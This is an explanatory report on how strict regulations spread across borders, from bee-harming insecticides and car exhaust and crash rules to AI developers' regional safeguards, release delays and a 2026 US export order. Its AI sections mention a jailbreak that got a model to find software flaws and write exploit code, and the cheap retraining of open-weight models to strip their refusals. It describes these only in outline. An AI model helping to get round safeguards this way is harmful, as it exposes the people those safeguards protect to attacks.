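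The EU has banned two insecticides that harm bees, thiamethoxam and clothianidin, and passed a law that bars imported food containing more than the lowest detectable traces of them. A grower in Brazil who sells to Europe now has to keep these insecticides off that crop. If the grower cannot cheaply separate fields or harvests, Brazilian customers will get the same untreated crop. Meanwhile, European companies notified about 4,600 tonnes of products containing the two insecticides for export in 2024, and Brazil was among the main destinations.

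## Cars: exhaust limits and crash safety

Exhaust limits have spread to most large car markets, mainly because governments wrote them into law. Many governments long had no rule on crash protection, which varied widely even between cars sold under the same name. Carmakers are still often used as the standard example of firms that build one product for the strictest market and sell it everywhere.

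### California's waiver and the identical-standards clause

In 1967 the US Congress banned every state except California from setting its own exhaust limits for new cars. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts that early discussions favoured a ban in all 50 states, until California's members of Congress won an exception. California had begun controlling air pollution statewide a decade before the federal government. The court opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency* quotes the only remark about the exception during the debate, from a member who believed "the United States as a whole will benefit".

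California must ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban each time it changes its limits, and the agency can refuse only on a few narrow grounds. The agency has granted more than 75 waivers, according to the California Attorney General's Office, and more than 100 according to press reports.

Ten years later, Congress let other states adopt California's limits, on conditions set out in the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*. A state must have an approved plan for cleaning up its air, and it must adopt limits "identical to the California standards for which a waiver has been granted" at least two years before the model year they apply to. FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 7507* also forbids states to do anything that would create a "third vehicle", meaning a car different from the one certified in California.

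A state can copy California's exhaust limits or follow the federal ones, but it cannot adapt either to its own conditions. The states that later borrowed from California's frontier AI law did not face this restriction. Carmakers benefit because they never need more than two versions of a car for the whole country.

By September 2026, 16 states had adopted at least some of California's rules (Dow, 2026, *Vehicle emissions fight score update*). Thirteen states and D.C. followed the newest car rule, which required 35% of new cars to be electric in 2026 and all of them by 2035 (Ratchet+Wrench, *13 States and D.C. Remain Committed to California Emission Standards*).

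For much of this period, carmakers sold a California version with extra emission controls and a "49-state" version everywhere else. In the 1990s, New York and Massachusetts adopted California's limits, and other north-eastern states considered doing so. Carmakers responded by agreeing to sell cars cleaner than federal law required, in the north-east from the 1999 model year and nationwide from 2001. In return, participating states held off from adopting California's programme, which included a quota for electric cars. Ohio's legislature had not copied California's limits, but buyers there got cleaner cars because carmakers took seriously the threat that other states would.

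### The waivers that Congress revoked

In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three of California's waivers, including those for the electric-car rule and a similar rule on trucks. The EPA had reclassified the waivers as "rules", which Congress can cancel by a simple majority under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Congress cancelled all three, and President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June. California and ten other states sued the same day, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

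The repeal also removed the legal basis for the other states' copies, because those states may enforce only limits for which California holds a federal waiver. Normally a copied law stays in force until its own legislature changes it, even if the original is repealed. Four states had already delayed or stopped enforcing California's truck rules within two months in the spring of 2025, according to CCJ's *Vermont, Oregon pause adoption of California emission regs*.

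In June 2026 the EPA reclassified four more waivers, which cover cars and small engines such as those in garden equipment, and in July it reclassified two for boats. On 2 September Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the move with a preliminary injunction. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the order requires the EPA to withdraw or correct the reclassifications. The EPA said it was considering an appeal. A successful repeal would bar California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026).

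The injunction does not restore the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025. The lawsuit over those waivers was still undecided in early September, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*. At a hearing in February, the judge in that case said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*.

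Meanwhile, California has adopted stopgap regulations, which it was still revising in August 2026. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), noted in November 2025 that California still allowed manufacturers to certify cars to the federal limits instead.

### How the European limits spread

Most countries outside North America and Japan that wanted strict exhaust limits copied the EU's. The EU's numbered limits began with Euro 1, which came into force in 1992 and in practice required a catalytic converter, a device that breaks down pollutants in the exhaust. According to Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (2013), 67 countries, 36 of them developing, had adopted limits at least as strict as Euro 1 by 2009. All 67 used the Japanese, American or European limits, though no international agreement required them to.

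China and India, the two largest developing markets, followed the European steps closely. The table gives the year each level began to apply nationwide to new petrol models, with the delay behind the EU in brackets. Large cities such as Beijing and Delhi often applied the levels earlier.

| Level | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 1 | 1992 | 2000 (8 years) | 2000 (8 years) |
| Euro 2 | 1996 | 2004 (8 years) | 2005 (9 years) |
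| Euro 3 | 2000 | 2007 (7 years) | 2010 (10 years) |
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 2010 (5 years) | 2017 (12 years) |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 2017 (8 years) | skipped |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 2020 (6 years) | 2020 (6 years) |

China's earlier standards were plain copies, but its latest combines European and American requirements and makes some limits stricter than either. India skipped a level to catch up, so its refineries had to supply much cleaner petrol and diesel nationwide by April 2020.

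Fuel quality explains some of the delay elsewhere. Sulphur in petrol and diesel damages advanced emission controls, so a country has to cut the sulphur in its fuel before cars built to the strictest limits will work properly. South Africa has required only Euro 2 since 2008, although BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen build cars there that meet European limits and ship them to Europe. Refiners had little reason to invest, and the government repeatedly postponed the deadline for cleaner fuel.

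### Whether trade carried the rule

Vogel's California effect predicts that a country will tighten its own limits when its carmakers export to strict markets. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, tested this on up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country's limits from 0, for none or anything weaker than Euro 1, to 4, for Euro 4. They then calculated how exposed each country was to strict foreign markets:

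exposure = the sum, over all foreign markets, of (exports of cars and parts to that market × that market's grade)

Suppose a country exports $2 billion of cars and parts to a market at Euro 5 and $1 billion to a market at Euro 1. Its exposure is 2 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 11. A country that exports $3 billion to markets without limits has an exposure of zero.

Perkins and Neumayer compared the limits in force in 2008 with trade from the five years before. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure through exports raised the odds of having a limit one level stricter by 90%. That would raise a 20% chance of reaching the higher level to about 32%. A similar increase in foreign investment in the car industry raised the odds by 45%. They also compared each country with itself from 1993 to 2008, which rules out permanent differences between countries as the explanation. The export effect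 remained. The investment effect did not, but the investment data had many gaps.

Saikawa studied when countries first adopted exhaust limits of about the Euro 1 level, using data on 129 countries between 1980 and 2000. In her event-history model, a rise of 25 percentage points in the share of a country's car exports going to markets with such limits raised the odds of adoption in the following year by about 56%. Because adoption occurred in only about 1% of country-years, the yearly chance would rise only to about 1.6%. Countries were also more likely to adopt if they had a weak position in export markets and so faced more pressure from rival exporters. Foreign aid made no measurable difference. Membership of environmental organisations did, although Saikawa concedes that membership may be a poor measure of learning.

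Saikawa also estimated that exporters that had adopted limits sold more cars to importers that already had them. She puts the increase at 120% when both countries had limits rather than only the exporter, but the coefficients in her main results imply about 98%. Developing countries that adopted limits also exported more cars, but whether the importer had limits too made no statistically significant difference for them. Saikawa suggests that the poorer of these countries may gain because, by adopting limits, they signal to other developing countries that they can build cars with catalytic converters.

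Both studies measure laws, so they are evidence that trade encouraged legislative copying, but they don't show whether carmakers had already put cleaner cars on the market at home. Their evidence for the lobbying step comes from individual countries, and Germany is the best example. Its carmakers exported heavily to the United States, where strict limits had forced them to develop cleaner cars. In the 1980s, with the public worried about acid rain, Germany pressed for stricter limits across the European Community. Such limits favored German firms over European rivals without the technology. France, which exported few cars to America, had earlier vetoed a proposal to adopt the American limits in Europe.

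China fits this pattern less well because it exported few cars before it adopted European limits in 2000. Saikawa interviewed 41 people there, including 18 managers in the car industry, and reports that firms with the technology to meet the limits lobbied for them, while other domestic firms strongly opposed them. In a later article, *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, Saikawa and Urpelainen accept that pressure from export markets cannot explain China's decision. They argue that a government can adopt strict limits so that foreign firms bring in better technology. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015) give this some support in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*. They found that patents on emission controls flowed more between countries when their limits became more alike, however strict those limits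 were.

### Shared engines, different catalysts

Carmakers voluntarily use some clean technology in countries that don't require it. Perkins and Neumayer explain that a firm designing a model for several countries will usually choose a basic engine that can meet the strictest limit among them, so the engine may be cleaner than the laxer countries require. Ford and others also set minimum internal standards for countries with weak rules or none.

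Carmakers generally configure the catalytic converter, by contrast, for each country's rules, because an efficient converter costs much more to make. In the earlier decision rule, D is high for the engine, which takes years to develop, and low for the converter, which factories can vary without redesigning the rest of the car. The converter also adds to the cost of every car sold (x), and few buyers will pay for cleaner air that mostly benefits other people. A firm therefore has reason to use the same engine across countries and economise on the converter, which removes much of the pollution.

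Saikawa quotes a Vietnamese newspaper's report that local carmakers could meet strict limits "but they won't exert themselves unless the government forces them to". Carmakers' global designs made the limits cheaper to adopt, and most of the cleaner cars were on the road because of legislation.

### The UN agreement and the American rulebook

Crash rules, like many other vehicle rules, come in two main families. The first rests on a UN agreement signed in Geneva in 1958. Its members, now about sixty, include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Experts from member governments write common regulations for areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and each member decides which ones to apply. An authority in one member country tests a new model, or the relevant part of it, and issues a type approval. Every other member that applies the same regulation must accept that approval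 without repeating the test.

The agreement makes copying easier because a government that applies a UN regulation gets a finished text and can rely on foreign approvals instead of building its own crash laboratory. But membership doesn't commit a country to any particular level of safety, since a member can apply the regulation on headlamps and ignore the one on frontal crashes. Some governments copy UN regulations without joining, as India did when it based its crash tests on them.

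The United States never joined the UN system for approving vehicles. Its carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the government later buys and tests cars and orders recalls. American rules require a car to protect adults who aren't wearing seat belts, which affects the design of airbags, while the UN frontal test uses belted dummies. A car that passes one set of tests may need changes to pass the other, even if both sets are equally demanding.

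Carmakers that sell in both America and Europe therefore already keep at least two versions of many models, with separate paperwork and test programmes. They also organise production by region, so a factory in India or Brazil mainly serves its own region and buys from nearby suppliers. Adding a cheaper version for that region means ordering different parts for an existing production line.

Suppose, for illustration, that airbags and a stronger body add $150 to the cost of a car, and the firm sells 200,000 cars a year in a country that doesn't require this equipment. Giving every buyer there the safer car would cost $30 million a year. Designing and testing a cheaper version would cost $20 million once, or about $3.3 million a year if the model lasts six years. The firm would build two versions unless safety brought in enough extra sales. At 20,000 cars a year, the equipment would cost only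 $3 million a year, so selling only the safer car would be slightly cheaper.

### The same name and a weaker car

Global NCAP, a British charity that coordinates independent crash-testing programmes, tested five small cars sold in India and published the results in January 2014. It drove each one at 64 km/h into a barrier that overlapped 40% of the car's front. All five got zero stars for adult protection. The basic versions had no airbags. Three of the cars, the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800, the Tata Nano and the Hyundai i10, had bodies so weak that Global NCAP did not expect airbags to help.

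The i10, which Hyundai built in Chennai for India and for export, is the clearest example. The European version had earned four stars in a 2008 test by Euro NCAP, Europe's equivalent programme. The two tests were six years apart and the scoring had changed, but the gap in results was too large for those factors to explain fully. The same factory could evidently build a safer car for markets with stricter rules and better-informed buyers.

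The Volkswagen Polo's body held up in the Indian test, but the car scored zero stars because it had no airbags. Volkswagen stopped selling that version in India, and Global NCAP gave the version with two airbags four stars. India had not yet changed its law, so Volkswagen was responding to publicity.

Latin NCAP, which runs the programme in Latin America and the Caribbean, found similar gaps. In 2021 it gave zero stars to the Suzuki Swift. The version sold there had two airbags as standard, while the European version had six, along with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. The Chevrolet Onix, then the best-selling car in Brazil, got zero stars in 2017 because it protected people poorly in a side impact. General Motors strengthened the doors and body, and the Onix earned three stars the next year.

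The two organisations want stricter laws and choose cars that support their case, so their results can't show how often carmakers sell weaker versions. The results are reliable evidence that large firms sold weaker versions of popular models. They also show that publicity could change a design without legislation, one model at a time.

### After India and Brazil set their own rules

From October 2017, India required new models to pass a frontal crash test at 56 km/h and a side-impact test, and two years later it extended the requirement to all cars. It required a driver's airbag from July 2019 and one for the front passenger from the start of 2022. Maruti Suzuki stopped making the Omni, a small van from the 1980s, because it could not meet the crash rules. Every other mass-market car had to pass the tests or leave the market, including models that neither Global NCAP nor the newspapers had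 examined.

The law set only a minimum. In 2020 the Maruti Suzuki S-Presso, which complied with it and had one airbag as standard, still got zero stars in Global NCAP's faster crash test. The government then proposed to require six airbags, but carmakers objected to the cost, and in 2023 it dropped the plan and started its own voluntary star ratings instead. By then, Indian firms had found that some buyers would pay for safety. In 2018 Tata's Nexon became the first Indian car to earn five stars, and Tata advertised the result heavily.

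Brazil required two front airbags and anti-lock brakes in all new cars from 2014. Volkswagen could not fit them to its Kombi van, so it ended production in December 2013, after more than fifty years. For decades, the company had sold far safer vans in Europe while it kept making the Kombi for Brazil.

Russia is a rare example of a country loosening car rules it had taken from abroad. It had copied the European exhaust limits and applied UN crash regulations. In May 2022, after sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine cut off many parts, the government temporarily allowed carmakers to sell cars without airbags or anti-lock brakes and with exhaust controls below Euro 1. AvtoVAZ, the largest carmaker in Russia, soon began selling a Lada Granta without airbags. The case shows that a government can remove a copied rule as quickly as a company can drop a voluntary one, but because shortages forced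 some of the changes, it does not show what AvtoVAZ would have done with parts available. Nine years before the 2022 change, Saikawa had written that no country had ever rescinded its exhaust limits.

### Used cars

Used-car exports bring designs made for strict markets to other countries, even if no legislature there copies the rules and no manufacturer decides to apply them there. The UN Environment Programme counted 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses exported from the EU, Japan and the United States between 2015 and 2018, with Africa receiving the largest share, about 40%. These vehicles met European, Japanese or American rules when new, but they reach the importing countries ten or twenty years later.

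A used car from Europe can be safer than a new one sold in Africa. In 2020 Global NCAP crashed a new Nissan NP300 Hardbody, a pickup sold in Africa, into a five-year-old Nissan Navara from Europe. The Hardbody's driver would probably have died, while the Navara's driver would probably have walked away. South Africa, where Nissan built the Hardbody, bars most imports of used cars to protect its car factories.

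A car's exhaust controls don't last as long as its steel frame. Dutch inspectors examined used vehicles bound for Africa and found that most were 16 to 20 years old and below the EU's Euro 4 emission standard. Thieves or dealers had cut the catalytic converters out of some for the precious metals. Fifteen West African governments agreed that from 2021 they would admit only vehicles that meet at least Euro 4. They copied an EU standard and applied it to cars that the EU's own limits had already shaped. The rule depends on customs officers checking that the converter is still there.

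## What AI developers keep the same worldwide and what they change by region

A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT consists of several layers that its developer can change separately. A regional version of one layer may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a regional version of another takes an afternoon. A developer may therefore apply one safety rule worldwide and another in a single country, much as carmakers often build one engine for many countries and vary the catalytic converter.

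### The layers of a deployed model

The bottom layer of an AI model is its pre-trained weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The developer sets them by training the model on an enormous collection of text, images and other data, which for a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. If a government banned training on personal data collected without a legal ground, or on instructions for making dangerous viruses, a regional version would need a second training run, because developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of particular data afterwards.

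Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers, which teaches it, among other things, to decline dangerous requests. Repeating only this stage for a region takes far less computing than repeating the earlier training, but the developer has to test each version and make every improvement twice. Anthropic has made separate models for one group of customers, US national security agencies. These models, announced in June 2025, refuse less often when they handle classified material.

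Filters, also called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers on the developer's servers and block the dangerous ones. Because they are separate from the model, a developer can set them differently for each account. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 as one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. The general public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

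System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduced a passage from Claude's instructions in August 2026 that gives the model facts about events after its training ended and directions for discussing them. A company could add a paragraph for users in one country at almost no cost. But instructions are a weak safeguard, because a model doesn't always follow them and businesses that build products on a model usually write their own instructions.

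Access rules determine who may use which model. A developer can usually tell a user's country from an internet address or a payment card, but learning someone's age or nationality is much harder.

Features include voice conversation, image recognition and the apps through which people use the model. Documents are what the developer publishes about the model, such as the summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that most developers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used. Anyone in the world can read these summaries, so a document written for one regulator also informs people elsewhere, much as the test data behind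 REACH did.

| Layer | Cost of a regional version | A safety rule that a developer could meet in this layer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | A second training run, and separate versions of everything built on it | No training on instructions for making dangerous viruses |
| Later training | A shorter training run and a second round of tests | The model must be trained to decline certain requests |
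| Filters | Low, since the developer can set them for each account | The service must screen requests for help with cyberattacks |
| System instructions | Almost nothing | The chatbot must identify itself as a machine |
| Access rules | Low by country, high by age or nationality | No access for children |
| Features | Low for an optional feature, higher for one built into a device | No imitation of real people's voices |
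| Documents | The cost of writing them | The developer must publish its test results |

The wording of a rule affects which layer of the product a developer changes. If a law bars chatbots from helping users build weapons, the developer can choose how to comply, and the cheapest way is a filter for that country. A filter won't satisfy a law that restricts training data. Rules about training are therefore more likely to change the product in other countries than rules about how the finished service behaves.

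### When one version is cheaper

The earlier decision rule compares x, the profit a firm loses in the lax market by selling one version everywhere, with D, the cost of keeping two versions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer expects to earn $4 billion in the lax market over a model's life.

| Rule in the strict market | x | D | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a type of training data, which makes the model slightly worse | $40 million | $500 million | One version |
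| Add a filter that sometimes blocks harmless requests | $40 million | $2 million | Two versions |
| Show a notice that the chatbot is a machine | $0.2 million | $1 million | One version |

Developers follow the training rule worldwide because a second model is expensive, and they show the notice everywhere because hardly anyone minds it. They use the filter only in the strict market because it annoys customers and is easy to switch off elsewhere.

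Developers don't always vary their safeguards by region. Anthropic applied Fable 5's filters worldwide, although they block many harmless requests and the company admitted that many users had complained they were too broad. It could easily have varied them, because Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, but it gave that version to particular organisations it trusted, not to whole countries.

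The purpose of the filter probably explains this. A privacy notice protects the person who reads it, so a German notice works even if only people in Germany see it. A filter against cyberattacks protects other people from the user, who may be in a different country from the victim. If Anthropic filtered only German accounts, someone could still attack a German hospital by using an account in another country or disguising their internet address. A developer that wants to prevent such attacks, or fears being blamed for one, has reason to filter everywhere, regardless of what the law requires. Worldwide filters are therefore weak evidence that a strict country's rule has spread. To attribute them to the rule, a researcher would have to show that the developer would otherwise have filtered less.

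### Release dates in Europe

Much of the systematic evidence on regional differences concerns release dates. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

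Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so the 68 cases whose causes the study examined probably count a model twice if it arrived late in both places. GovAI tentatively identified regulation as the main cause in 56 cases, and the main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text models. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

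Public sources include companies' own statements, and companies have an interest in blaming regulation. Comparing the EU with Britain is more informative, because Britain kept a data protection law very similar to the GDPR when it left the EU. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applies to language models. Enforcement also seemed to explain why German websites used fewer trackers than Brazilian ones under similar laws.

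GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. The test is weak, however, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not yet enforce them. Markeviciute reports in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies still cite the Act and the EU's competition rules for large platforms when they explain why a service is late.

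Delays became less common, and in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed a publicly released model in the EU or Britain. GovAI suggests that regulators had clarified the law and that the companies had more reason to release models widely because they had turned from research to selling products. In the decision rule, P, the profit available in Europe, had risen, so companies would give up more profit by staying away.

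The study measures when models were released and does not show whether the European and American versions were identical. A model that reached Berlin and Boston on the same day may have had different filters, instructions or features in each city. Even if the two versions were identical, the developer may have changed nothing to satisfy European law. The study therefore does not show that European rules shaped American products in the 89% of releases that reached the EU without delay.

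Some of the delays show companies treating a model differently from the app built on it. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it was the highest-ranked model on an index of AI capabilities. European software companies could use it immediately through Anthropic's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model, but European consumers waited 71 days for the web app.

### Two products withheld from the EU

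Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies, and about 15% in Britain. In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. In July it announced that it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

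Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, so it used the licence to withhold its multimodal models, which can read images, from the EU. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to these models, though people in the EU could still use products that others had built with them. The text-only models stayed available, and the exclusion did not cover Britain.

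European data protection law mainly concerned the training data, but Meta responded by changing its access rules to exclude Europeans. Training a separate European model would have been expensive, and leaving the disputed data out of the worldwide model might have made it worse for everyone. Meta also gave the models away, so it lost little direct revenue by excluding Europeans. The decision rule predicts withdrawal in such a case, and users in other countries still got the model Meta had planned.

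On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it could not currently launch Siri AI, its redesigned digital assistant, on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU. The obstacle was the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), Apple said that it had proposed an EU version that would comply with the Act and limit the personal data virtual assistants could reach, and that the European Commission had accepted none of its suggestions over several months.

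If Apple's account is accurate, the company was ready to make a second version of Siri AI for Europe but could not agree with the regulator on an acceptable one, so cost was not the obstacle. However, Apple was in a dispute with the Commission and had reason to present itself as the cooperative side. The Act is also a competition law, so the case is better evidence of how firms separate markets than of how safety rules spread.

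Meta and Apple both excluded one region and continued elsewhere. In the same month, a US government order forced Anthropic to exclude certain people, which it could not do without excluding everyone.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Three days after Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department imposed an export control on them. Export controls normally limit which goods and technical information may go abroad, but this one required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official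 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 point out flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

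According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic did so because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Americans lost access even though the order did not cover them. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone.

The models returned in stages:

1. Over the first weekend, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026).
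2. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported.
3. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the control on both models. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.
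4. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, 19 days after switching it off.

Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. The filter also flags more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Anthropic applied it to all Fable 5 users worldwide, so programmers in Germany, for example, now get more false alarms because of an objection raised in Washington.

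The filter covered more people than the rule behind it. The government had objected to foreigners' access, but filtering only foreigners would have required the same nationality check that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic might have blocked the technique anyway, since it regularly updates its filters against new jailbreaks. The order probably affected the speed and strictness of the change more than whether it happened.

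### Nationality and location

The decision rule assumes that a firm that leaves one market keeps its profit in the other. Anthropic could not do that in June because it could not tell which customers it was still allowed to serve. For about two weeks, D was so high that the company gave up all its income from the two models, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

Anthropic may eventually be able to separate users by nationality. The order left no time to build a check, and the company's explanation was about verifying people "in real-time". Two weeks later it could serve selected American institutions, which are far easier to identify than individuals.

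Anthropic was also starting to check some users' identities. From 8 July its privacy policy allowed it to ask for a government document and a selfie. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the checks were unrelated to the order and applied to a small group of accounts flagged for possible violations. The checks could not have satisfied the order, because the policy did not cover business subscriptions and Anthropic accepted driving licences, which usually don't prove nationality. This supports the spokesperson's account over Techzine's speculation that Anthropic wanted to bring the two models back.

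Checking everyone would be expensive. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. At an assumed $1 per check, checking 200 million users would cost $200 million, not counting the loss of users who would refuse. In February 2026 the chat platform Discord chose Persona, the identity-checking company that Anthropic uses, for age checks and then dropped it after users objected.

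Business customers are a harder problem. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that many business customers build a model into internal tools, sales platforms or automated agents. Anthropic then receives requests from the customer's software and may not know who is making them. If a foreign employee of an Ohio company uses the tool, the company may be exporting the model even though nothing leaves Ohio. Anthropic would have to rely on its customers to check their own staff.

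These obstacles make a rule based on nationality hard to apply to only some users, but they don't affect a rule based on location. A location rule treats an American and a Brazilian in Paris the same, and their internet addresses are usually enough to show where they are. European safety rules mostly depend on where a firm offers its service or where the output is used, so the June case is weak evidence that AI developers will be unable to make separate versions for Europe.

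The cost of checking people is also likely to fall, because developers have other reasons to build the systems. Many new state and national laws require technology platforms to verify users' ages, the Miami Herald reports. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that future US rules could stop it serving customers linked to China and require new access controls, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026). Once a company has paid for such a system, it can reuse it cheaply. If Anthropic later receives a similar order, it may be able to cut off only the people named in the order.

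Before the order was lifted, GovAI concluded that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. This was true of Fable 5 for 19 days, though one case does not establish a pattern. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard on an earlier version of the prospectus, reports that Anthropic warned investors the government could take similar action again.

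### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

The June order pushed Anthropic towards a stricter product, but in the same year the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, pushed for a looser one. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that keeps a supplier out of certain government work.

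Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 9 March it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the designation under a 2018 law on government purchasing (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it for its speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). On 25 September a divided panel of the appeals court upheld the designation, finding that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

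Contract terms are about the cheapest part of a product to vary. Anthropic could have given the Pentagon looser terms without a second model, and it had already trained special versions for national security customers. D was therefore close to zero, while keeping the limits was expensive. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses". A firm that followed the decision rule would have made an exception for the Pentagon.

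Anthropic did not, so the cost of separate versions cannot explain its uniform policy. It may have acted on principle, or because an exception would have damaged its standing with employees and other customers. Bradford gave reputation as a reason why firms that could divide their products sometimes choose not to. The dispute shows that a powerful customer can make a uniform safety commitment very costly. No legislature had imposed the two limits, so Anthropic could legally have dropped them. The August ruling, if it stands, protects a company from punishment for its views, but a government may still buy from a competitor with fewer conditions.

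### Open weights after release

Everything described so far depends on the developer running the model on computers it controls. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model independently. The download includes the effects of training but not the filters, system instructions and access rules on the developer's servers.

Users with modest computing power can also train a downloaded model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the caution of companies that keep their models closed protects people only until open models catch up, because users can then run equally capable models without safeguards. Abilities that look dangerous today may also become common quickly. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, AI agents' success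 rate rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, excluding Mythos.

If a developer wants a safeguard to work in one country, it has to train it into the file for all countries or not publish the weights. If it published a laxer file elsewhere, people in the strict market would soon have that one too. Meta's licence kept law-abiding European companies away from its multimodal models, but it didn't make the files any harder to copy. Open weights are in this sense the least divisible AI product. A rule that applies before publication, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities, can therefore affect users worldwide, but the developer can't enforce any condition afterwards.

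The effects of a Chinese content rule spread abroad through published model weights. Since August 2023, China has required chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". The rule does not cover services that developers offer only abroad. But when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, people who ran it on their own computers in other countries found that it avoided questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A month later Perplexity, an American search company, published a version it had retrained to answer such questions. Retraining could remove a safeguard against weapons in the same way.

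Governments can still regulate services built on open weights. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights. An Italian company that offers a service built on those weights has to obey Italian and EU law. Private users who run the model at home are much harder to regulate.

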